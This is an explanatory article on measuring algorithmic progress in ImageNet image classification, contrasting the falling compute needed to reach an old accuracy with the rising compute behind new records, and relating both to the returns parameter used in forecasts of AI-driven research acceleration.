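# Catch-up efficiency and frontier advance in image classification: two measures of AI research progress

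## Accuracy, training cost and the returns parameter

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows. Since 2012 the best programs for it have been neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Any such network can be described by its accuracy, which is how often it names the picture correctly, and by how much computation its training took. Progress can take two forms. Researchers may match an earlier network's accuracy with less training computation, which is a gain in catch-up efficiency, or they may reach an accuracy that no network had reached before, which is a frontier advance. These can happen at different rates. The difference matters outside computer vision because forecasters use rates of this kind to estimate whether AI systems that did AI research would accelerate their own progress.

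### ImageNet and its scores

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs that paid crowd workers helped to sort into nearly 22,000 categories. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that from 2012 onward the contest used 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for checking a program during development, and 100,000 for the final test, whose labels the organisers withheld.

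Each image has a single label, but a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The contest therefore let a program give five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images that a program gets right under this rule. Top-1 accuracy counts only the program's most confident answer, so it is stricter. Russakovsky and colleagues found that both scores ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5. Papers since then have reported either score, so a figure such as "80% on ImageNet" is ambiguous unless the score is named.

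*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 error (100% minus top-5 accuracy) for five of the contest years. It was 28.2% in 2010, before neural networks entered, and 16.4% in 2012, when a network now known as AlexNet won. It then fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. This series measures only frontier advance, because the contest ranked entries by accuracy, regardless of training cost.

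### Counting the cost of a training run

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, about 60 million of them in AlexNet. To set those numbers during training, the computer runs a small batch of images through the network and compares the answers with the labels. It then works backwards through the arithmetic to find whether each number should go up or down, adjusts each one slightly, and goes on to the next batch. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch.

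The usual measure of cost is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions or multiplications of the kind that chips perform by the trillion. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, count them as a product:

training compute = FLOPs per image × images per epoch × epochs

The paper's figures for AlexNet are 0.77 billion FLOPs per image, 1.28 million images and 90 epochs, which multiply to about 8.9 × 10^16 FLOPs. The table OpenAI published alongside the paper lists the same run at 3.1 teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is 10^12 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOPs, so the table's figure is about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOPs, three times the product above. The product probably omits the backward pass of each training step. The 0.77 billion FLOPs cover only one image's forward pass through the network, and by a common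 rule of thumb the backward pass takes about twice as many.

The factor of three cancels when one run's training compute is divided by another's. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, needed 0.39 billion FLOPs per image and only 4 epochs to match AlexNet, and (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) gives the 44-fold reduction the paper is known for. "Matching AlexNet" here means reaching 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of the open-source copy that Hernandez and Brown trained. The original 2012 contest entry scored 83.6%.

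These counts are estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet's training at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOPs, nearly twice the OpenAI figure, so a ratio is safest when both of its terms come from the same count. The convention also covers only the final, successful run. It leaves out failed attempts and the automated searches that some teams use to find a good network design, which can use far more compute than the final run.

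### Three ways to compare two dates

Accuracy rises with training compute and with the date, since a team that starts later can use methods published in the meantime. Accuracy also depends on the number of training images, which Erdil and Besiroglu include in their model, but that number stays constant as long as everyone trains on the same 1.28 million. The table below gives invented top-5 accuracies for a field in which the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold every three years.

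| Training compute | 2012 methods | 2015 methods | 2018 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| 10 units | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| 100 units | no run | 90% | 93% |
| 1,000 units | no run | no run | 96% |

Catch-up efficiency measures how quickly the training cost of reaching a fixed accuracy, called the threshold, falls. In the table, reaching a threshold of 80% took 10 units in 2012 and 1 unit in 2018. This is a tenfold fall in six years, or a halving time of about 22 months.

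Frontier advance tracks the best accuracy in each column, regardless of training cost, which rises from 80% to 90% to 96%. Better methods and bigger budgets together produced this rise, but how much each contributed can't be determined from these three figures alone.

Each row of the table shows progress at a fixed amount of compute. With ten units, models reached 80% accuracy in 2012, 85% in 2015 and 88% in 2018. OpenAI compares this to inflation in reverse, because a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

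Only catch-up efficiency is measured directly as a multiple of compute. The other two are measured in percentage points, which are awkward to convert into a growth rate. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points.

The standard remedy is to convert accuracy into effective compute, the training compute an older method would have needed to match a newer result. The research organisation Epoch AI explains the idea with a line that plots capability against training compute. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. If the old and new lines are parallel, the shift is the same at every level of capability, so starting from an accuracy already reached gives the same gain as starting from a fixed compute budget.

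The conversion requires values that are missing from the invented table. Working out how many units the 2012 methods would have needed to reach 88% requires knowing what they would have scored at 100 or 1,000 units, and nobody trained such a network. A compute multiple for the frontier, or for a constant budget, therefore depends on estimated results, whereas the 80% comparison uses only runs that took place.

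### The takeoff question

Suppose AI systems take over AI research. They improve the software, which lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. This loop could speed up with each cycle or gradually die out. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for these outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle", and treats which one occurs as a question about the returns to research effort.

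The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual equation in 1995, as a description of productivity in a whole economy:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

A is the efficiency of the technology, and E is the research effort put into it. The left side is the proportional growth rate of A. On the right, θ is a constant that scales this rate. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as ideas accumulate. With β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort can sustain. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more effort is applied at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and λ falls below 1 when they duplicate each other's work.

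The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the ratio of the two exponents. It is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. Doubling the input therefore doubles efficiency when r = 1 and quadruples it when r = 2.

Nobody observes λ or β directly, but under steady growth their ratio follows from two rates that people can measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the derivation (they write I where the equation above has E). Suppose that A and E both grow exponentially, at constant rates g_A and g_E. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The term A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β g_A while E^λ grows at the rate λ g_E, and the product stays level only if the two cancel:

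λ g_E = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

Any error in the efficiency rate therefore causes the same percentage error in r. If two analysts use the same figure for research effort, but one measures efficiency growing twice as fast, that analyst will report twice the r. Equivalently, r is the doubling time of research effort divided by the halving time of the compute requirement. If effort doubles every 12 months, a halving time of 16 months gives r = 0.75, and one of 8 months gives r = 1.5.

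The shortcut of dividing growth rates depends on the assumption that growth is steady. For the chess engine Stockfish, which has unusually rich data, Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns parameter at 2.4 using the shortcut and at about 0.83 by fitting the whole equation to the time series. They recommend the shortcut only for rough estimates. Fitting the whole equation still depends on A, however, because it also starts from a measured series for A.

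### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Once AI systems do all the research, effort is no longer a separate quantity. Let c be the stock of compute that runs them, and let A be the number of human-equivalent research hours that one unit of compute yields. Then E = cA. With c constant, substituting this into the equation gives

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ − β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, the growth rate increases, and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer. If the two are equal, r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and A grows exponentially.

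Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes one year. With r = 1.5, the next three doublings take about 0.84, 0.71 and 0.59 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes only 6.3 years in total. In the equation, A therefore goes to infinity at a definite date, which economists call hyperbolic growth. No real system does this, and some limit that the equation leaves out would take hold long before that date. With r = 0.75, the next three doublings take 1.09, 1.19 and 1.30 years, so efficiency still improves without end, but ever more slowly. These two values of r came from halving times of 8 and 16 months, so in this example a factor of two in the measured rate is the difference between acceleration and slowdown.

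Epoch AI qualifies the model in two ways. Holding c constant makes acceleration harder to show, because a growing stock of compute would add to research effort even if software did not improve. But the model treats thinking as the only input to research, so it overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on large experiments that better software does not make much cheaper.

A is also difficult to measure. In the loop, A is the research that a unit of compute yields when an AI system runs. The ImageNet record measures the resources needed to train a classifier, and Epoch AI warns that training efficiency does not exactly match the quantity in the model. Anyone who uses the record must therefore choose which measured rate should stand in for the growth of A, and in which unit. Erdil and colleagues describe two approaches in machine learning, one that tracks the resources needed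 to reach a fixed threshold and one that fits a model to many results and extracts an average efficiency, and they find neither completely satisfactory. Among the units, counting FLOPs comes closest to isolating better methods. A price in dollars also falls when chips get cheaper or when engineers keep them busier, and training time also falls when a team spreads the work over more machines.

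## The case for tracking the cost of an old accuracy

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by how much computation it needs to finish a fixed task. Every correct sorting method produces the same ordered list, so the methods differ only in how many operations they need. To sort n items, quicksort needs on average a number of operations proportional to n log n, while many simpler methods need a number proportional to n². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million operations versus a trillion. Neural networks are harder to compare this way because their answers are approximate, and two networks can differ in both accuracy and computation. Hernandez and Brown proposed holding accuracy constant and comparing the computation needed to reach it.

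Other parts of computing have long records of this kind. Hernandez and Brown cite Robert Bixby's tests of commercial software for mixed-integer programming, the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers. On 1,892 real problems, with hardware held fixed, the software became about 500,000 times faster in 20 years, doubling in speed every 13 months. Bixby ran a company that sells such software, so he had a reason to show large gains. But he capped each run at 30,000 seconds, which made the early programs look faster than they were and so understated the speedup.

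The method can also show a lack of progress. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) describes a 2021 survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of 113 algorithm problems. Algorithms for around half of the problems barely improved, while those for between 30% and 43% improved at least as fast as Moore's law, taken here to mean that the price of computing halves every two years.

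### What a fixed threshold offers

Catch-up efficiency compares actual runs, and the result is a ratio, so a halving means the same thing anywhere in the series. The significance of a five-point gain in accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. From 89%, it removes a little under half of a network's errors, while from 94.99% it removes all but one in 500.

A ratio of compute can also be compared across tasks, unlike the usual scores, because translation programs and game-playing programs each have their own scoring systems. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the Transformer, a 2017 network design, matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled about every six months, much faster than in image classification. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *AI and efficiency*, extends the comparison to other technologies, giving doubling times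 of 10 months for DNA sequencing, two years for transistor density and six years for solar energy.

Unlike a gain in percentage points, an efficiency ratio can also be multiplied by the growth in compute. The compute in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet over the same years. They multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They call this estimate speculative, since it applies an efficiency gain from small image classifiers to the largest systems of 2018.

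Accuracy also becomes a less useful measure of progress as scores approach 100%, because little room for improvement remains. Hernandez and Brown note that programs took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a language test. The cost of reaching an old score can keep falling even when accuracy has little room left to rise.

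Anyone who trains a network and logs its accuracy along the way already has the data for this measure, because the amount of training needed to reach a threshold is one point on that curve. Groups with small budgets can set efficiency records even when they can't afford a record-breaking accuracy. The measure is also useful for policy because it shows how soon others will be able to reproduce what only a rich laboratory can do today. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. They point out that the same efficiency gains also let the rich laboratory improve its own results, which a fixed threshold does not record.

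### The design and the record

Hernandez and Brown worked out training compute themselves instead of taking it from the original papers. For most of the networks, they trained open-source versions with the suggested settings, mainly using the example models that come with the programming library PyTorch. They trained for 90 epochs and based each network's training compute on the first epoch at which it matched their retrained AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy. To test whether the suggested settings were reasonable, they tried three starting learning rates and three amounts of decay on one network, ResNet-18, and the suggested combination did best. They did little other tuning.

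They compared AlexNet with 15 later networks. The table shows the five that set a new record for low training compute. Their publication dates come from *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, OpenAI's public list of the results.

| Network | Published | Epochs needed | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
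| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet did more than twice as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but needed only 8 passes through the data. ShuffleNet did 5.5 times less arithmetic per pass than AlexNet but needed three times as many passes as GoogLeNet. Measuring only the arithmetic per image or only the number of passes would have missed much of the progress.

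Most new networks did not set a record for the least compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and two needed more compute than AlexNet itself. VGG-11 needed about 1.4 times as much, although its final accuracy was almost eight points higher. A network can therefore be clearly more accurate than an earlier one but have worse catch-up efficiency.

### From 44-fold to 16 months

A 44-fold fall amounts to about 5.5 halvings, since log₂ 44 ≈ 5.46. Spread over seven years, or 84 months, this gives

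84 / 5.46 ≈ 15.4 months per halving

Hernandez and Brown report a halving time of 16 months. The small difference may come from fitting a trend to all the records instead of only the first and last. A straight line through the logarithms of the six total savings gives 15.8 months. One of the paper's tables lists the period as six years, which would imply 13 months, but the publication dates are seven years apart. At 16 months per halving, efficiency grows by about 68% a year. Moore's law would have cut the cost of computing only 11-fold over the same seven years.

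Progress was less even than the average suggests. The training compute required halved about every 13 months between AlexNet and GoogLeNet and about every 23 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet. ShuffleNet then nearly halved it again within three months. Six data points are too few to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down.

Hernandez and Brown checked whether the rate would differ at another threshold, 92.9% top-5 accuracy, the level of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. They report that EfficientNet-b1, a larger version of EfficientNet-b0, reached this level four years later with a tenth of the compute, and they give a halving time of 17 months. These figures conflict, because a tenfold fall over four years means a halving about every 14 months.

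The factor of 10 is probably the mistake. ResNet-50 needs 3.86 billion FLOPs per image and presumably took all 90 epochs, as the threshold was its final accuracy. EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) puts its cost at 1.40 billion operations per image, counting multiplications and additions separately. Hernandez and Brown's figures run at about half that paper's, apparently because they count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, so the comparable number is about 0.70 billion. The ratio is then

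(3.86 × 90) / (0.70 × 71) ≈ 7

A sevenfold fall in compute over four years matches the published halving time of 17 months. OpenAI lists the two training runs at 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a ratio of 23, but the second figure appears to leave out the backward pass. Tripling it to correct for this lowers the ratio to 7.6. The halving time is therefore better supported than the factor published beside it. It is still based on a single pair of networks, and Erdil and Besiroglu later argued that the rate depends heavily on the accuracy threshold.

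### What made training cheaper

Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques:

- Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections inside a network, which saves arithmetic.
- Batch normalisation rescales the values inside the network for each batch of images, which makes training faster and more stable.
- Residual connections are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer.
- Architecture search uses a program to find a good design.
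- Appropriate scaling means choosing a network of the right size for the target accuracy.

The evidence for the individual contributions is thin. Hernandez and Brown removed features from networks in a few cases, but they relied mostly on what the designers had credited, and they warn that designers have an incentive to stress whatever is new. For batch normalisation, they cite its inventors, who reported a 14-fold saving on a different network. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet without it, they failed entirely. They tested scaling directly by shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, which made it 2.1 times more efficient. They credit architecture search with EfficientNet's 1.8-fold gain over ShuffleNet.

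The estimate for sparsity is GoogLeNet's whole gain of 4.3 times, because GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration. This fits poorly with the split in the table, because the obvious benefit of sparsity is less arithmetic per image. GoogLeNet needed more arithmetic per image than AlexNet, and its gain came only from needing fewer epochs of training. The total saving is much better established than any division of it among the five techniques.

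### How fragile the number is

Several design choices affected the 44-fold figure. The most important was the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far training adjusts the network's numbers at each step. PyTorch's suggested schedule kept the rate constant between periodic tenfold cuts. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut, so their epoch counts reflected the timing of the cut more than anything about the networks. Hernandez and Brown therefore lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original stepped schedule. This change often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

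This treats the two sides of the comparison differently. The saving could still count as real progress if a smooth schedule is itself a better training method, but part of it would then come from the schedule rather than the networks. Hernandez and Brown do not report how AlexNet would have done with the same schedule.

A separate problem is that the final figure depends on EfficientNet results from the model's own designers. One of them, Mingxing Tan, ran an extra experiment that shortened the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate is low, from five epochs to one, which suits a test of early learning. The epoch count is also coarse, since EfficientNet-b0 needed only 4. If it had needed 5, the saving would have been 36-fold.

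The compute used to train AlexNet depends on when training stopped. The model reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if the original AlexNet had trained for 62 epochs, the total reduction in training compute would have been 30-fold.

These errors matter less for the halving time, because it depends on the logarithm of the saving:

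| Total saving over seven years | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 11-fold | 24 months |
| 22-fold | 19 months |
| 30-fold | 17 months |
| 44-fold | 15 months |
| 88-fold | 13 months |

The first two rows show the halving time if the true saving were smaller by a factor of 4 or 2, the size of the learning-rate effect. Starting from GoogLeNet instead of AlexNet also gives about 17 months, so the result does not depend on how long AlexNet trained. A halving time of 8 months would require a saving of about 1,400-fold, far more than these choices could produce. For AlexNet's level of accuracy, a range of roughly 13 to 24 months is easier to defend than the single figure of 16.

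Other biases make the measured saving too small. Designers tune a network for its final accuracy, so the later networks were never tuned to reach 79.1% quickly, and tuning them for that could only have increased the saving. Hernandez and Brown also believe that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original, which would have made the oldest network appear to need less compute than it did. The count ignores savings from less precise arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. It also starts with AlexNet, so it omits the earlier progress that made 79.1% accuracy possible, which Hernandez and Brown think was probably the larger part. However, the count also leaves out the search that designed EfficientNet and all the tuning runs, which makes the saving look larger.

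### The series after 2019

OpenAI meant the series to continue. In 2020 it published its list of records and invited researchers to submit new ones, with the rule that a network could learn only from ImageNet. The repository, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), opened on 13 April 2020, and as of January 2025 it had not changed since 1 June 2020. Its newest AlexNet-level entry was still EfficientNet. No one appears to have extended the series elsewhere. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using training compute in AI regulation, describes research on algorithmic efficiency as sparse and cites only four papers on it.

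One of the four is the study by Erdil and Besiroglu, which Pilz and colleagues describe as extending the analysis to 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to the published results of more than a hundred networks. They left out re-implementations like those Hernandez and Brown had used, because they considered the reported accuracies unreliable. Their headline halving time of nine months is an average from that equation, not a direct measurement of the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it does not contradict the older figure.

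Another approach also fixed the accuracy but measured training time. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracks results from MLPerf, an industry contest to train networks to a set standard as fast as possible. The best ImageNet time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, a factor of about eight in 19 months. Entrants used more and more chips over that period, so the drop in time does not measure how much less computation the training took.

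Researchers now apply the method to language models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it the "lines on a graph" approach. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so each line is based on only a few points, and some imply implausible rates such as 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses these direct comparisons only to sanity-check a fitted model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on them more and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

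The closest successor to the AlexNet series is probably the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed score on eight identical chips. Its organisers keep the training data the same, limit the model's size, and publish the code and training curve for every record. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates from these records that efficiency in FLOPs grew about 1.6-fold a year, so the compute needed halved roughly every 18 months. That is close to the AlexNet rate and far slower than MIRI's. Much of the gap with MIRI's rate probably arises because the models in its comparison could also benefit from better data, larger designs and further training after the main run.

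## The case for tracking the cost of a higher accuracy

A series that tracks the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy can begin only once some network has reached that accuracy. Hernandez and Brown use AlexNet as their baseline, so their series counts its arrival as no progress, even though it was one of the largest jumps in accuracy in the ImageNet record. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) report in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that the 2010 winner combined hand-designed descriptions of edges and texture with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Two years later, AlexNet's top-5 error was a little over half that of the 2010 winner.

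Without AlexNet's ideas, a team would have had to scale up one of these older systems until it scored as well as AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown believe AlexNet saved a significant amount of compute compared with that approach, but they do not estimate how much. They make a similar comparison between DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go. They suggest that scaling up DQN to AlphaGo's level at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute.

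Hernandez and Brown suspect that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than afterwards. This is plausible, because a team often reaches a new accuracy when a new method has just made it feasible, and a threshold series starts too late to include the resulting reduction in compute. For many problems, the only method available far enough back was brute-force search, and the reduction relative to that is astronomical. The problem recurs at every later record, since a series fixed at AlexNet's accuracy does not measure how much compute was saved by the ideas that first made 85% or 90% top-1 accuracy possible. Hernandez and Brown therefore warn that their 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress in image classification.

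There is also a practical reason to track computation, since few papers on image classification report it, while nearly all report accuracy. In a 2022 revision of their paper, Thompson and colleagues found 208 ImageNet models in the literature, only 80 of which were described in enough detail to count the operations.

### Effective compute

Hernandez and Brown base effective compute on a counterfactual in which a team scales up the methods of 2012 until they match the best systems of 2018. The team may use more compute, a larger network, the extra data that network needs, and some tuning, but no cleverer ideas.

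Nobody can observe how many FLOPs this would take. Hernandez and Brown first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but researchers today can't unlearn what they know. They mention that one could instead give the same problems to able physicists and mathematicians who have never studied modern machine learning, and keep the modern results from them, but they say this would be very expensive.

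They got their 7.5-million-fold estimate for 2012 to 2018 by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used by the largest training runs by the 25-fold saving in compute at AlexNet's accuracy, instead of running the experiment. The 300,000 figure is reliable because they restrict the claim to runs near the 2018 peak in size. At the original Moore's-law rate, better chips would account for only a factor of about 8 in that growth, and longer runs on more chips would account for the rest.

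The factor of 25 is the uncertain one, and Hernandez and Brown think it is probably too low. Their main reason is that it leaves out the contribution of first-time results such as AlexNet, which they think might be 100-fold or more. They also measured a larger gain in translation. In Go, one research group cut the compute needed 8-fold in a year, and in the video game Dota another cut it 5-fold in two months. Further gains of only 3-fold in Go and 5-fold in Dota over the following five years would match the gain in vision. Some efficiency gains apply only to the task on which researchers found them, so 25 could be too high for other fields, but Hernandez and Brown judge this effect to be smaller.

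The missing factor could change the relative importance of hardware and ideas. The 300,000-fold growth in compute is about 18.2 doublings and the 25-fold saving from better methods is about 4.6, so methods account for about a fifth of the total. An extra factor of 100 would raise the saving from methods to 2,500-fold, or 11.3 doublings, and their share to 38%. Hernandez and Brown say they can't tell which of the two contributed more.

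### What lower error has cost

Thompson and colleagues studied the frontier directly, by asking how much more computation goes with a lower error across the published literature. They fitted a power law:

compute ∝ (1 / error)^k

Halving the error then multiplies compute by 2^k. They argue from statistical theory that k should be at least 4. Prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Very flexible networks also need more adjustable numbers as the data grow, so the network must be four times larger. Training compute scales with the product of data and network size, so it grows by a factor of 16, or 2^4.

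The ImageNet record turned out to be much steeper than this. The table compares the first version of the paper with the 2022 revision, using top-1 error.

| | 2020 version | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed, all tasks | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet models in the fit | 51 | 80 |
| Exponent k (95% interval) | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| Compute multiple to halve the error | about 500 | about 4,400 |
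| Record error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Projected compute for 5% error | 10^28 FLOPs | 10^26 FLOPs |
| Projected cost of 5% error | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The revision's text gives the multiple as more than 5,000 because it rounds the exponent up to 12.5. In the revised fit, computation alone explained 71% of the variation, up from 43%.

The exponent rose while the projected cost fell a hundredfold, probably because the projections come from a separate fit, based on the hardware and training time that papers reported. That fit's exponent fell from about 14 in 2020 to 10.8 in 2022. Cutting error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 100,000 times the compute with an exponent of 14, and cutting it from 9% to 5% takes about 570 times with 10.8. Both figures match the multiples that the two versions give. The choice of curve affects the projection even more than the choice of data. An exponential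 curve fitted the revised data roughly as well, but it puts the compute needed for 5% error at 10^30 FLOPs instead of 10^26.

When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the revised fit, three years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. The compute needed therefore halved about every 11 months, compared with every 16 months for the AlexNet series. At the faster rate, it fell 100-fold over the six years to 2018 instead of 25-fold, which supports Hernandez and Brown's suspicion that their factor was low. With research effort doubling every 12 months, the faster rate raises the returns parameter r from 0.75 to about 1.1.

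However, the faster rate comes from models at every level of accuracy, and the 2020 version gives two reasons for caution in applying it to the frontier. Better methods may improve performance less at the frontier than away from it. Finding better methods may also take more compute, in which case some of the saving attributed to ideas is due to larger experiments.

### The record models

The table lists five networks that held or matched the best published top-1 accuracy in their time.

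| Network | Year | Top-1 accuracy | Training compute (FLOPs) | Data beyond ImageNet's 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 63% | 4.7 × 10^17 | none |
| NASNet-A | 2018 | 82.7% | over 4.7 × 10^20 | none |
| NoisyStudent | 2019 | 88.4% | about 2 × 10^22 | unlabelled images from a 300-million-image Google collection |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | 2020 | 90.2% | about 4 × 10^22 | the same collection |
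| CoCa | 2022 | 91.0% | about 10^23 | billions of labelled or captioned images |

The compute figures vary in quality. AlexNet's is Erdil and Besiroglu's count. NASNet-A's comes from Thompson and his co-authors, who wrote in a 2021 magazine article, quoted by Mind Matters (2021), that the network halved AlexNet's error with more than 1,000 times the computing. Thompson and colleagues also report that NoisyStudent used about 1,000 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 6 days, and that Meta Pseudo Labels used 2,048 TPU cores (also about 1,000 chips) for 11 days. The table's figures for these two models are the number of chips multiplied by the time, a peak of 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and a typical utilisation of 30%. CoCa's figure is read from the fitted curve, so it can't be used to test that curve.

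From AlexNet to CoCa, the record error rate fell to about a quarter of what it had been, while the compute used to set the record rose about 200,000-fold. In the first seven of those ten years, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold. Tracking only that decline would miss how much more compute it took to set each new record.

The table also allows a small test of the 2020 projections. Between NoisyStudent and Meta Pseudo Labels, the error fell from 11.6% to 9.8%. Under the two exponents in the 2020 version, 9 and 14, this should have taken about 5 or 11 times the compute, but it took less than twice as much. The two networks share the same basic design, so most of the gain probably came from a better way of using the unlabelled images. This is only one pair, but like the later cut in the projected bill, it suggests that the first version was too pessimistic about the next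 step.

The longer forecast was too optimistic about the date. The 2021 article suggested that, if recent gains continued, the best systems would reach 5% error by 2025, and that getting there would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The error was still well above 5% at the end of 2025. The emissions projection remains untested because nobody has used that much compute on image classification. Compute on that scale does exist, since the largest language-model runs have now passed 10^26 FLOPs, but its owners chose to use it for other tasks.

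### Whether the record still moves

The frontier on ImageNet has nearly stopped advancing. Codesota's *ImageNet-1K*, an online leaderboard, still ranked CoCa first in May 2026, with a record it dates to May 2022. It marks the benchmark as saturated, with no meaningful change in the best score for more than two years. The leaderboard is incomplete, and a few later papers report scores between 91% and just over 92%, but even these would mean a gain of about one point in several years.

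Recent papers claim records mainly in narrower categories. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% under linear probing, in which researchers freeze a trained network and fit only a final layer to ImageNet's labels. Most of its training images are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the run or compare it on equal terms. *ViT-5* (2026) uses only ImageNet's training images and reaches 86.0%, compared with 85.4% for the best earlier network of its type and 85.5% for the best convolutional network, the older type that includes AlexNet. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2021 network that scored around 87% without extra data, so ViT-5 is an advance for one family of designs, and the overall record without extra data may not have risen in five years.

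*StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) reports much higher accuracies, near 96%, but its test differs from ordinary ImageNet scoring, which treats every image separately. It feeds the network 16 images at a time in the order of the validation set, which groups images by class, and pools evidence across each batch. On average, 92% of the images in a batch belong to the same class. This method suits video or a factory inspection line, where neighbouring images usually show the same thing.

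Frontier advance was therefore a useful measure on ImageNet from 2012 to about 2022, and it has little to record there now.

### A bounded score

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on ImageNet the practical limit is lower. About a fifth of the images show more than one kind of object, and top-1 accuracy counts only one of them as correct. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that the dataset's limitations are well documented and that an evaluation is only as good as its labels. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect better guesses about which object the labellers chose.

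The lack of a natural ratio scale is a more serious difficulty for calculating a growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, as a natural scale for a bounded score. It suits the top of the range because each further point of accuracy raises the odds by more as the score nears 100%. Between AlexNet and CoCa, the odds of a right answer rose 5.9-fold, or about 20% a year, while the error fell 4.1-fold, or about 15% a year. Both rates describe the same ten years of records, and the records don't show which one belongs in the equation for r. Using the odds would give an r about a quarter larger than using the error.

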